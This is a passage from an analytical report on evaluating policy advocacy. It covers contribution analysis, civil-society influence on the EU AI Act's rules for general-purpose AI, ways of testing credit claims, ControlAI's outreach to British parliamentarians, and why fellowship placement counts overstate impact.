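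Mayne left the second question out deliberately. Nielsen and Lemire quote him as writing in 2011 that the method "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument", because in a complex setting nobody can separate an intervention from its surroundings. *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg 2023) traces how his views changed on whether the method could, or should, also answer counterfactual questions. Leaving those questions out is a serious loss for a funder choosing between grants, but an avoidable one, since an evaluator who has already listed the rival packages can ask how close each one was to being complete.

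### Advocacy evaluations in practice

*Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (Kane, Levine and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to advocacy, using five cases from American state and national policy. It added a seventh step, in which advocates use the findings to improve their work.

Contribution analysis has been used to study the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition that wanted to reform American foreign aid. In 2010 President Obama signed a directive on global development, PPD-6. In a talk based on the brief, Kane and Levine (2018) separated three questions about the influence the coalition may have had: how far it contributed to the directive being issued, to its content, and to the changes that followed. Separating them is useful because the answers can differ. The White House had ordered a review of development policy in 2009, so it might well have issued some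 directive without the coalition, even if the coalition changed the content.

The evaluation covered the years 2008 to 2016 and four policy outcomes. One was committee chairman Howard Berman's attempt to rewrite the main foreign aid law. His bill never passed, and including it makes the evaluation more credible than a review of successes alone. *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy* (Ingran, San Martin and Veillette, 2017), the coalition's own summary, reports the evaluators' conclusion that the coalition's work had helped bring reform principles into the mainstream of the aid debate. They also found that its members had achieved more together than they would have separately, and that its work with Congress had built support in both parties. They noted missed opportunities, particularly on the congressional directives and presidential initiatives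 that limit how flexibly agencies can spend aid.

These conclusions are plausible but would be hard to refute. "Helped" can mean anything from a decisive role to a marginal one, and nobody observed the same members working separately. The Hewlett Foundation funded the coalition and commissioned the evaluation, and RK Evaluation & Strategies' *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* describes the evaluators as working closely with the coalition. Close cooperation gives evaluators better access to records but makes unwelcome findings more awkward to report.

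Evaluators often apply the method loosely. Hopkins (2021), in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, draws on five advocacy evaluations by the consultancy Itad, none of which followed all six steps fully and in order. When Itad asked the audience at a 2019 evaluation conference whether anyone had done so, no one raised a hand. In a German case, the evaluators had to soften their findings because an election had left parliament unsettled and they couldn't interview a member whose account they needed.

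In March 2026 the World Bank's evaluation group published *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, in which Ton, Delahais and colleagues (2026) keep Mayne's six steps but expect evaluators to repeat them as evidence comes in. According to the World Bank's summary, evaluators should first explain how the change happened, and only then work out where the intervention fits. They should revise the theory as they learn more and, throughout the process, involve people with different views of the events. The bank had reason to want a common standard because an internal review had found that its evaluators used the method inconsistently or too little.

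In policy work, it matters a good deal that the evaluator starts from the policy change rather than the campaign, because a campaign's records will show meetings, reports and phone calls that could have led to a law. An evaluator who starts from the law and asks who wrote each draft may find that the important decisions were made in meetings the campaigners did not attend.

### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

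The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on risky uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 that companies can adapt to many tasks. The final Act does, and since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Did civil-society groups help bring about the addition of these rules?

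The groups' theory of change would be that they notice the gap and explain it in submissions and meetings. Officials and members of the European Parliament then accept the argument and write general-purpose AI into their drafts, and the new rules survive the final negotiations. The theory assumes that the drafters had not already noticed the gap, and that industry could not get the rules removed later.

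The first link is well documented. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked the Commission to cover general-purpose systems. An evaluator can test the later links by comparing the drafts. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position before negotiating a final text. The country that chairs the Council prepares its drafts, and the chair rotates every six months.

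| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Outside the Act unless a company gives the system a regulated purpose |
| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Duties for developers if others could put the system to high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Council position | Similar duties, with the details left to a later Commission measure |
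| June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate, more detailed duties for "foundation models" |
| November 2023 | Paper from France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct in place of binding rules |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Binding duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most capable |

The strongest rival explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Millions of people were soon using a general-purpose model, and legislators could hardly pass an AI law that ignored it. An evaluator can sometimes rule out a rival explanation with a simple logical test. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) cites the example of checking dates, since a cause that arrived after a change cannot explain it. ChatGPT cannot explain the Council's drafts, because national ambassadors approved the Council's text on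 November 18, twelve days before the release. Ministers adopted that text in early December.

ChatGPT passes the check for everything that came later, including the Parliament's much more detailed rules. The Council's version left the actual duties to a later measure, which the Commission would write after consulting industry and assessing the costs. Without ChatGPT, those duties might have been weak or delayed by years.

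Industry lobbying helps narrow down the other explanations. In September 2022 OpenAI told EU officials in a white paper that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall mainly on companies that put models to risky uses. The largest developers were therefore not the source of the 2022 duties. But the Slovenian draft of 2021, the first to mention general-purpose AI, suited those developers quite well. Its appearance a few months after the Future of Life Institute's submission is therefore poor evidence that the submission succeeded.

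The French draft also has rival explanations. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, and in August 2021 Stanford researchers published a widely read report on foundation models, so officials may have seen the gap themselves. European companies that build products on other firms' models also had a commercial reason to want those firms to share the legal duties. A national interest may explain France's later change of position, since the French model developer Mistral was founded in April 2023, after the French draft but before France's paper with Germany and Italy.

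Civil-society groups continued lobbying after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 more than 50 researchers and organisations urged legislators not to exempt general-purpose AI. Their appeal came too late to affect the Council's position, but it may have strengthened the Parliament's, which passed by 499 votes to 28. The Parliament's negotiators then insisted on binding rules despite opposition from France, Germany and Italy. The large majority and worldwide attention to ChatGPT probably gave them enough reason to do so without the appeal.

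There is moderate evidence that civil-society groups were among several actors who argued early for covering general-purpose AI, and that they probably helped get duties for its developers into the Council's 2022 drafts. The timing and content fit this claim, but the drafts don't show where the officials got the idea. There is only weak evidence for the stronger claim that the final Act would have lacked such rules without these groups. If an evaluator puts the chance that the groups contributed at 65%, and the chance that legislators would have acted after ChatGPT anyway at 80%, the chance that the groups made the difference is 0.65 × 0.2, or 13%. Both inputs are judgements, but to reach a much higher estimate, an evaluator would have to argue that the Parliament might have left general-purpose models out of an AI law in 2023.

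The groups could still have changed the content of the rules. Because the Council already had a position on general-purpose AI, its negotiators had accepted that developers should have some duties before the 2023 talks began. An evaluator could check whether the groups influenced the drafts by requesting the Slovenian and French working papers under the EU's access-to-documents rules and comparing their wording with the groups' submissions. She could also ask the officials who wrote the drafts what they had planned before any group contacted them.

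### How large was the contribution?

Funders usually want to know how much their money achieved, but contribution analysis alone doesn't provide a figure. Mayne (2019) argues in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors* that there is probably no quantitative answer. He suggests first deciding whether "importance" means how influential people think a factor was, the role it played, the money spent on it, or the size of the obstacle to change that it overcame.

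These meanings can produce different rankings. People who worked on the AI Act might name ChatGPT as the greatest influence, because everyone remembers it. A ranking by money would put technology companies far ahead of civil-society groups, although the companies failed to keep binding duties out of the Act. A ranking by obstacles might favour whoever persuaded officials in early 2022, when few voters had heard of these models, to regulate their developers. A funder learns very little from a report that calls a group "an important contributor" without specifying which meaning is intended.

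Ton and colleagues, including Mayne, are somewhat more hopeful. They accept that evaluators cannot give a figure when several actors could achieve nothing without each other, but they think evaluators can estimate a plausible range in other cases.

One example is the evaluation of a programme in Ethiopia that supported private businesses. Evaluators surveyed firms and compared profit growth between those that had received support and those that had not, allowing for differences such as sector and region. They also asked supported firms how much the programme had influenced any change, which gave a second estimate. They used case studies to check whether suppliers would have improved their services anyway. They then fed low and high estimates into a model of the Ethiopian economy to get a range for the number of jobs created.

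This is a sensible design, but the numbers came from a survey of many firms, including some that received no support. The contribution analysis organised the research and showed where the numbers applied. With a single law, there is no group of similar laws to survey, so the example gives little hope of measuring how much civil-society groups contributed to the AI Act. Bayesian updating, the other approach that Ton and colleagues discuss, usually measures confidence that a contribution was made, not its size.

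### Can the method find that an effort did nothing?

A common criticism of contribution analysis is that evaluators who use it rarely conclude that a programme contributed nothing. In comments on Mayne's 2012 paper, the evaluator Rick Davies objected that contribution claims are too easy to make if a cause need only be "likely" necessary. He quoted another evaluator, Michael Patton, who worried that stakeholders would always find some link between what a programme did and what they had hoped for.

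If that is right, a positive finding is weak evidence of a contribution. Suppose evaluators report a contribution in 95% of cases where there was one and in 80% of cases where there was not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so a positive report raises a prior of 30% only to 34%. If a serious search for rival explanations cut the false positive rate from 80% to 30%, the same report would raise the prior to 58%. The method's value therefore depends heavily on this search, which a busy evaluator can easily skip.

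Hopkins reports that evaluators rarely have the resources to examine more than a handful of rival explanations in depth, and that confirmation bias is a particular danger because the work focuses on the theory of change. By the later steps, everyone is tired and inclined to settle for the first draft of the contribution story. Ton and colleagues concede that evaluators often can't give each rival explanation as much time as the programme they were hired to study.

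Delahais, in *Contribution analysis*, accepts that the method can overestimate contributions, but argues that starting from the change reduces the risk. He also recommends applying the same empirical tests to rival explanations as to the programme, while warning that too many tests can become confusing. Overestimation remains a concern in one of his examples, which is simplified from a real evaluation. Managers at a foundation that supports life-science research believed that its contribution could be significant, and the evaluators identified eight kinds of contribution. They also found that the foundation made more difference to research teams than to institutions. That helps the foundation decide where to spend next, but a sceptic would want to know what finding would have counted against the managers' belief.

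Mayne's defence in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019) was that a robust theory of change guards against bias, and that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central to the claim. He also argued that outside causes play only a limited role in establishing a contribution. This makes sense under his definition, because an evaluator who verifies every link in one package has shown that the package worked, whatever else was going on, but she has not shown that the outcome depended on it. Delahais, by contrast, lists careful testing of alternative explanations among the main features that distinguish contribution analysis from looser methods. His emphasis is better for a funder interested in counterfactual impact.

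Contribution analysis sometimes produces negative findings. In Ethiopia, the case studies found that the programme had improved firms' performance in only some sectors, and the evaluators removed the others from their estimate of jobs. They had interviewed people who were likely to have evidence against the programme's claims, if any existed. Advocacy evaluators can do the same by interviewing opponents, rival groups and officials who ignored the campaign. Hopkins suggests giving a different team member the job of "bias detector" at each workshop.

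Contribution analysis takes time, and Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced practitioners who could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore examine fewer claims and spend more on testing the rival explanation most likely to have produced the outcome alone. For the AI Act, the evaluator should find out what the Parliament's negotiators would have proposed in 2023 if the Council's text had not mentioned general-purpose AI, even though this requires studying legislators and the effect of ChatGPT more than the groups whose impact the funder wants to know.

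## Testimony, credit claims and comparisons between campaigns

A careful contribution analysis costs more than many grants can cover, so funders often judge policy work by cheaper evidence. They read groups' own impact reports, talk to officials, and count how often policymakers have cited a group, met its staff or signed its statements.

### Impact reports and outcome harvesting

A group's staff write its impact report from their own records and choose what to include. Two entries in *The climate pivot* (2025), from the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an American climate group, show how much credit claims vary. In October 2025 the Illinois legislature lifted a decades-old ban on new nuclear plants, and CATF writes that it had maintained "an aggressive advocacy presence" in the state for two years. A reader learns only that the group was active and the law passed. In Louisiana, CATF writes that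 it came up with the idea for a state task force on hydrogen, found a legislator to sponsor it and won industry support. An evaluator can check the Louisiana claim by asking the sponsor who first suggested the task force.

Impact reports tend to claim too much credit, because groups need money and failures don't attract it. *Our approach to charity*, by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, points out that charities answer to donors rather than to the people they serve, so the ones that thrive may just be good at marketing. Groups may also claim too little credit, as when one gives a minister an idea and stays silent so that the minister can take the credit.

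Even an honest group may not know what it achieved. In late 2023 the advocacy group 1Day Sooner pressed the World Health Organization to speed up its approval of a malaria vaccine, partly by encouraging journalists to ask about the delay. 1Day Sooner's staff expected to wait until January or later, but the approval came a few days before Christmas. The group's leader wrote afterwards that they did not know whether they had sped it up.

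Outcome harvesting is a more structured way to collect this kind of evidence. Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed it for programmes whose results are hard to predict. An evaluator starts by searching documents and interviewing staff for changes in what officials, parties or companies did, rather than starting from the group's plan. For each change, she records who did what, when, and how the group contributed. She then asks outsiders who know about the events whether they agree with this account.

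Names and dates make false claims easier to catch. But staff report many of the changes in an outcome harvest, and they tend to remember the welcome ones they worked on, so the harvest can easily miss setbacks and changes that other people brought about.

### Interviews with officials and bellwethers

Evaluators usually find officials to interview through the group being evaluated or through public records of who worked on a bill. An official who likes the group may exaggerate its role, while one who wants to seem independent may deny that any lobbyist influenced her. Alumni surveys, which ask former fellows what a programme did for them, have similar problems. An evaluator can weigh testimony by its likelihood ratio, as in process tracing, but she needs some idea of what the witness would have said if the group had had no influence.

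Reputation is weaker evidence still, because people often repeat what they have heard. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2012) treats a strong reputation as a reason to investigate a charity, but thinks it important to find out what the reputation is based on. It gives the example of a hospital that health professionals often visit, which probably provides good care because it would otherwise struggle to keep their respect. Officials who praise a think tank may never have had a comparable chance to see whether its work changes policy.

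Bellwether interviews reduce the temptation to flatter the group being evaluated. The evaluator picks perhaps 15 influential people who follow policy closely, such as legislators, senior aides, journalists and business leaders, including many with no connection to the issue. She tells them the general subject but doesn't name the group or the issue it works on. She first asks which issues they expect to reach the agenda, then asks about the one she is studying. If three of the 15 raise that issue unprompted before a campaign and nine do so afterwards, it has probably become more prominent.

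However, the interviews don't establish why bellwethers mention an issue. Most would now mention AI whether or not a particular group had campaigned on it. It would be more informative if they brought up a proposal that only one group had been making. The method can also understate a group's influence, because a quiet change to a bill's wording may matter a great deal without any bellwether hearing about it.

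### Policy citations

To count citations, an evaluator searches speeches, committee reports and government papers for a group's name or publications. Evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation defended this kind of evidence in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. *The Widget Effect*, a 2009 New Teacher Project report that the foundation had helped pay for, argued that schools should distinguish between good and bad teachers. Arne Duncan, then the US education secretary, soon cited it in a speech. The evaluators called this "clear and objective evidence" that the project was having an impact. They measured a later report's success by its media coverage and downloads.

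The citation proves that Duncan or his speechwriter knew of the report. It is much weaker evidence that the report changed his policy, because a secretary who already wanted to reform teacher evaluation would have looked for research to quote. Citation counts can also understate influence, since the aide who copied two analysts' definition into the breach-reporting bill would not have added a footnote.

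### Checking claims with independent referees

Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* describes how its researchers build the best case for a grant and then ask internal and external reviewers to find holes in it. With policy groups, they also use independent referees and written sources to confirm or contradict a group's account of its victories. They rank witnesses by how much they know and what they would gain by misleading:

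1. Well-informed people with a reason to play down the group's role, such as a rival organisation.
2. Well-informed people with no reason to mislead, such as officials who worked on the policy.
3. Well-informed people with a reason to exaggerate, such as the group's campaign partners.
4. People who know less about what happened.

This ranking is sensible and easy to apply. Rivals' accounts need some care, because a trade association may raise money by warning its members how powerful its opponents are. Officials in the second category may also be less neutral than they look if they want the group's help with their next bill.

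Referees and documents are more reliable about what happened than about what would have happened otherwise, so an evaluator should also ask officials what they had planned to recommend before the group briefed them.

Founders Pledge makes numerical forecasts about future grants that it can later check. It notes that a campaign with a 1% chance of success is worth 1,000 times as much as one with the same goal and a 0.001% chance. Evaluators can hardly distinguish such small probabilities through interviews, and a forecaster would need a very long record to show that she can.

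### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

In their 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that funders should mostly evaluate advocates rather than single campaigns. Luck affects any one result too much, and a tactic that worked once may fail once opponents adapt. Funders should therefore ask whether an organisation reads politics well, attracts talented people and changes its methods when they stop working. They should spread their money over many bets, expect most to fail, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest period they can.

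Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who has to work from partial and biased sources. The evaluator needs to know which groups policymakers take seriously, but groups that compete for money may judge each other too harshly, and friends may be too generous. Many people will not speak frankly to a consultant they have just met. Teles and Schmitt therefore want foundation staff to follow the politics closely themselves, as staff at many conservative foundations did by reading their grantees' work instead of asking for metrics.

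Their approach depends on a funder being able to recognise skill directly, because wins and losses are very weak evidence of it. Suppose a skilled group raises each bill's chance of passing from 30% to 34%. Over 20 bills it can expect 6.8 victories, compared with 6 for a group that makes no difference, and luck alone typically moves the total by about two. The difference would stand out clearly from chance only after more than 500 bills. A foundation officer who believes she can spot skill will seldom get enough evidence to find out if she is wrong, and her closeness to grantees may bias her in their favour.

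Professional evaluators objected that they already had useful tools. Devlin-Foltz, who ran an advocacy evaluation programme at the Aspen Institute, agreed that evaluation can rarely establish precisely who caused a change, but said it can help groups find out which of their assumptions were wrong. The Walton evaluators went further and argued that a plan with measurable steps suits advocacy as well as services. Teles and Schmitt replied to the first critics that one popular planning tool let users choose from 43 activities and results. They argued that anyone who picks from such a list is already relying on judgement and should admit it.

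Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), which encourages foundations to fund advocacy, also replied. She agreed that funders should look at many groups over several years, and had developed a way to measure their combined results. In *Measuring the Impacts of Advocacy and Community Organizing*, Ranghelli (2009) describes asking each group for its five most important victories in the past five years, and for people or documents that could confirm its role. Researchers then checked the claims with officials, newspapers and others. They left out a law protecting day labourers because the state had not enforced it and they found no evidence that workers had benefited.

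The return was the total value of all the victories divided by the groups' total spending on advocacy and organising. Ranghelli's *Leveraging Limited Dollars* reports that by the end of the project, 110 groups in 13 states had spent $231 million and helped win $26.6 billion in benefits, or $115 for every dollar spent.

Pooling the groups avoids dividing the credit among them, and the checks make the list of victories more trustworthy than an ordinary impact report. But the calculation credits the groups with the full value of each victory, as if the baseline probability had been zero. If 90% of the value would have come anyway, the return falls to $11.50. The figure also leaves out what allies outside the sample spent, and it counts wage increases as pure gain even though employers paid for them. Researchers chose established groups that local leaders had recommended, so the return is weak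 evidence about a typical advocacy grant. However, the total understates the benefits because it excludes those that were hard to price, such as cleaner water.

Ranghelli did not intend the return on investment as a precise figure, and accepted that nobody could show a causal link between a specific grant and a specific victory. Yet NCRP later told funders, in *Documented the return on investment for foundation funding of advocacy*, that the project had documented the benefits "beyond a shadow of a doubt". The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that advocacy may be a good investment even if the groups caused only a small part of what they helped to win.

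The same problem affects much larger programmes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, looked at a foundation that had spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use. If the foundation's work led 10 million people to stop smoking, it cost $70 per person. The foundation's evaluation gave a range of 5.3 to 14.2 million people, or $49 to $132 each. But if only a tenth of the 10 million stopped because of the foundation, the cost rises to $700 per person, so the uncertainty about credit can easily exceed the uncertainty about how many people stopped.

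### ControlAI's outreach to British parliamentarians

In a 2026 study, lgonza and a co-author use several of these kinds of evidence to assess ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. In December 2024 ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians it did not know. It offered to brief them on the risk of human extinction from AI and asked them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

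By May 5, 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in devolved legislatures. ControlAI had 9 to 15 staff, about three of whom worked on this outreach. The study compares the campaign with eight others and concludes that it was among the fastest and most resource-efficient. It also recommends giving ControlAI more funding, which it describes as likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

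The study shows that a small team without political contacts can persuade politicians from several parties to sign a statement on an unfamiliar danger. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI when the campaign began. Nobody could have signed ControlAI's statement if the group had not written it, so ControlAI's counterfactual impact on those signatures is close to the full 125. Its impact on what the signatories believe, or on what Parliament does, could be far smaller.

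The study discloses that its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which was founded by some ControlAI staff and collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on a draft. Campaign partners wrote the Founders Pledge ranking, and their data on ControlAI came from the group's impact report, website and staff. Outsiders can check public signatures fairly easily, but not the conversion rate.

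The conversion rate per meeting was about 48.5% among politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. This rate leaves out everyone who ignored or declined an invitation. If a group invites 1,000 politicians, meets 160 and persuades 78 to sign, its conversion rate is 49% per meeting but 8% per invitation. A funder who wants to know how many signatures a larger team would win also needs the rate per invitation.

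### The eight comparison campaigns

The study compares ControlAI with well-known and relatively successful campaigns. This sets a high standard for ControlAI, but it cannot show how often such campaigns fail. Several of the campaigns are also poor matches. One collected pledges from voters, another collected them from local councillors, and a third counts members of parliamentary groups that it built up over 40 years.

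The table covers the campaigns that are easiest to compare. Its rates are averages calculated from the study's figures, and a staff year is one person working full time on parliamentary outreach for a year.

| Campaign | What it asked for | Lawmakers per year | MPs per year | Lawmakers per staff year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signature on a statement about AI | 94 | 35 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Support for a climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 | 22–45 |
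| People's Pledge | Support for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signature on a motion for a climate law | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI does well on the total number of lawmakers, but much of its lead over Zero Hour comes from peers and members of devolved legislatures. The two campaigns recruited MPs at the same average rate, and People's Pledge recruited them more than twice as fast. ControlAI's staff were productive, but Zero Hour's may have been more so, depending on how many people worked on its outreach. Averages also favour young campaigns, because a campaign can approach the most sympathetic politicians first. Comparing the first 16 months of each campaign would be fairer.

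The campaigns also asked for different commitments. Backing a particular bill can demand more of an MP than signing a motion, which the study describes as a low commitment. It rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment, but part of the statement asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation, which many Labour MPs could support without taking a new position. The statement's sentence on extinction reports what scientists and company leaders have said, so a politician could sign without being sure they are right. Signing commits the politician more firmly to the claim that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.

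lgonza argues that ControlAI had a harder task because the other campaigns began with far more public recognition of their issues. That is a fair point about the start of the campaign, but it became less true over the following 16 months, as AI systems improved and concern about them grew. Some politicians who signed in 2026 might have called for regulation by then without meeting ControlAI. People's Pledge illustrates the problem. Polls put support for a referendum at 61% before it launched, so many of the 87 MPs it signed up probably already agreed with it.

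### The amendment

The study also cites two debates in the House of Lords and NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that MPs from several parties tabled on March 18, 2026. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

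This is better evidence of influence than the signatures, because ControlAI helped with the text and MPs used it. But the House had not considered the amendment when the study was written, and tabling an amendment doesn't change the law. An amendment from backbenchers normally needs the government's support to pass, and ministers were hearing mostly from industry. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. These counts don't measure influence either, but they suggest that ControlAI had much better access to backbenchers than to ministers.

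The recommendation to fund ControlAI therefore depends on how much 125 signatures raise the chance of an effective law, which recruitment rates do not measure. The Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, but it was chosen partly because it succeeded, so it cannot show how often signatures lead to legislation.

### Separating the campaign from the trend

ControlAI could learn a good deal by choosing at random whom to invite first. It has begun meeting politicians in Germany, where its work is at an earlier stage. It could take 600 members of the German parliament whom it has not yet approached, invite a random 300 to a briefing now, and invite the rest a year later. Researchers who did not know which members were in which group would then count those who raised the risks of advanced AI in speeches or written questions, leaving out anything ControlAI had arranged.

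If 10% of the invited members and 5% of the others took the action being measured, the estimated effect of an invitation would be five percentage points, with a plausible range of about one to nine. Rising public concern would affect both groups, so it could not explain the difference. The estimate would be too low if briefed members persuaded colleagues who were still waiting.

In Britain, where the campaign has already reached many of the most receptive politicians, researchers could compare signatories with similar members of the same party whom it has not briefed. They would need each member's record from before December 2024, because signatories may have been more worried about AI to begin with. A polling firm could also ask MPs about AI regulation in a survey covering many subjects, without mentioning ControlAI.

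The most useful evidence about the amendment would be Sobel's drafts and correspondence from before ControlAI contributed, which might show whether he already planned something similar. If ministers later adopt part of the amendment, an evaluator should ask the officials who advised them what they were considering before March 2026 and whether anyone ever mentioned the number of signatories.

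## Why placement counts are a weak measure

Fellowship programmes recruit specialists, train them and place them in government offices, legislatures or think tanks. Placements are easy to count, but they are only a proxy for the outcome of interest, which is usually better policy. TechCongress' *Meet the Fellows*, for example, reports 123 fellows placed in congressional offices and committees over ten years. The programme can evidently find people whom Congress will accept, but Congress might have made the same decisions without them.

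### The Horizon fellowship and its critics

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Fellows train part-time for about three months, then spend up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank, according to the 2026 call for applications reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Horizon pays their salaries, which range from $78,000 a year for junior fellows to over $190,000 for senior ones, and the host organisation directs their work. Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* reports more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, with another 35 fellows in 2026.

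Horizon also says that it matches nearly 100% of its fellows with a host and that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished by the time of writing stayed in policy or public service, and argues that more funding would bring more impact.

Critics treat the same placements as evidence of undue influence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* links Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, which is close to the movement. Some fellows have worked on export controls for advanced computer chips,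 which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has argued that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funders have a stake. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that hosts decide what fellows do. It has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

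Neither side has shown that a placement changed a decision. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the bill. The fellow may have suggested it, or Banks may already have wanted to restrict chip sales and taken on someone who could help with the details. Drafts and speeches from before the fellow arrived would help show which is true. The claim that Horizon gained influence over policy depends on the answer, but Stretton's objection does not, because a conflict of interest can be improper even if it changes nothing.

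Horizon's defence also creates a problem for some of its supporters. If hosts direct the work entirely, a donor can't assume that a placement will move policy in any particular direction. She can only expect the host to pursue its own aims with better technical knowledge, which may still be worth paying for.

### What a placement count leaves out

To get from a count to counterfactual impact, an evaluator needs to answer five questions about each placement.

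| Question | What placement and retention figures add | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Would this person have entered policy anyway? | Nothing | Other job offers and plans, recorded before selection |
| Would someone else have filled the seat? | Nothing | The host's budget and hiring plans before it met the fellow |
| How much better is the fellow than the next candidate? | Nothing | The host's view of its other candidates, or blind marking of their work |
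| Does the seat carry influence? | Only the name of the host | Drafts, decisions and records of who wrote them |
| How long does the person stay? | Some information, if the follow-up period is clear | Job histories at fixed intervals |

Horizon's retention rate is most relevant to the last question, but the call for applications does not specify how long after the fellowship the rate was measured. Someone who left a policy job after four months could count the same as someone who stayed for ten years.

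A high retention rate may also result from whom Horizon selects. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the programme has to choose people willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. Such people are also more likely to have entered government without Horizon. If 75% of them would have had policy jobs by now without the programme, a 90% retention rate represents a gain of 15 percentage points, compared with 70 points if only 20% would have.

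Founders Pledge also mentions an effect on fellows' decisions to enter public service, which is closer to what a funder needs to know. But a fellow can only guess what she would have done otherwise, and she may give the programme too much credit because it started her career.

The matching rate is even less informative. Hosts get a full-time specialist without paying the salary, so many would accept a fellow they only slightly wanted. If an office later hires the fellow with its own money, that is better evidence that it values the work.

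### From 20 placements to 5.2

Suppose a fellowship reports 20 placements. Half of the fellows would have taken similar policy jobs anyway, so the fellowship added nothing by placing them. Of the other ten seats, 40% would have stayed empty, and 60% would have gone to someone 80% as useful as the fellow. The net gain is

10 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 5.2 full equivalents.

A full equivalent is the value of one fellow in a seat that would otherwise have been empty. The four fellows in empty seats contribute 4 full equivalents, and the six in contested seats contribute 1.2, because each is a 20% improvement on the person she displaced.

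More generally, the gain from N placements is

N × (1 − a) × (1 − f × q),

where a is the share of fellows who would have entered policy anyway, f is the share of the remaining seats that someone else would have filled, and q is how useful that person would have been compared with the fellow. The table applies the formula to 20 placements.

| Would have entered policy anyway | Remaining seats otherwise filled | Usefulness of the other person | Net gain |
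|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 5.2 |
| 20% | 60% | 80% | 8.3 |
| 50% | None | Not applicable | 10.0 |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 14.4 |
| 80% | 100% | 90% | 0.4 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 36, although both programmes would report 20 placements. A larger programme can also achieve less than a smaller one. Under the assumptions in the last row, 60 placements would produce a gain of 1.2, less than a quarter of what the first programme achieved with 20.

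The gain from a placement can be negative. An engineer may understand AI models far better than the person she displaced but know much less about how to get an amendment through a committee. If all ten seats would otherwise have gone to people 20% more useful than the fellows, the programme's net effect is −2, where 1 is the contribution of one fellow.

The formula leaves out what the displaced candidate does next and what work the fellow gave up. The candidate may take another policy job and be just as useful there, in which case the loss from displacing them is smaller than it looks. If the fellow left a team that tested AI systems for dangerous behaviour, a full account would also subtract what that team lost.

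An evaluator also has to allow for the influence of each seat, and multiplying by an average can mislead her, because the most influential jobs probably attract the most applicants. Suppose the six contested seats each carry three times as much influence as the four that would have stayed empty. The average seat then has an influence of 2.2, and multiplying this by 5.2 gives 11.4. Adding up the seats one at a time gives

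4 × 1 + 6 × 3 × 0.2 = 7.6.

The average overstates the gain by half, because most of the influence is in seats where the fellow made the least difference.

A host's name is a poor guide to how much influence a placement has. Irwin (2026) reports in a Transformer article on AI staff in Congress that technical knowledge there usually comes from committee staff, who brief members. A member's personal staff then adapt the briefings to the member's priorities. The majority party hires most committee staff, so an election can reduce a staff position's influence even if no one changes jobs.

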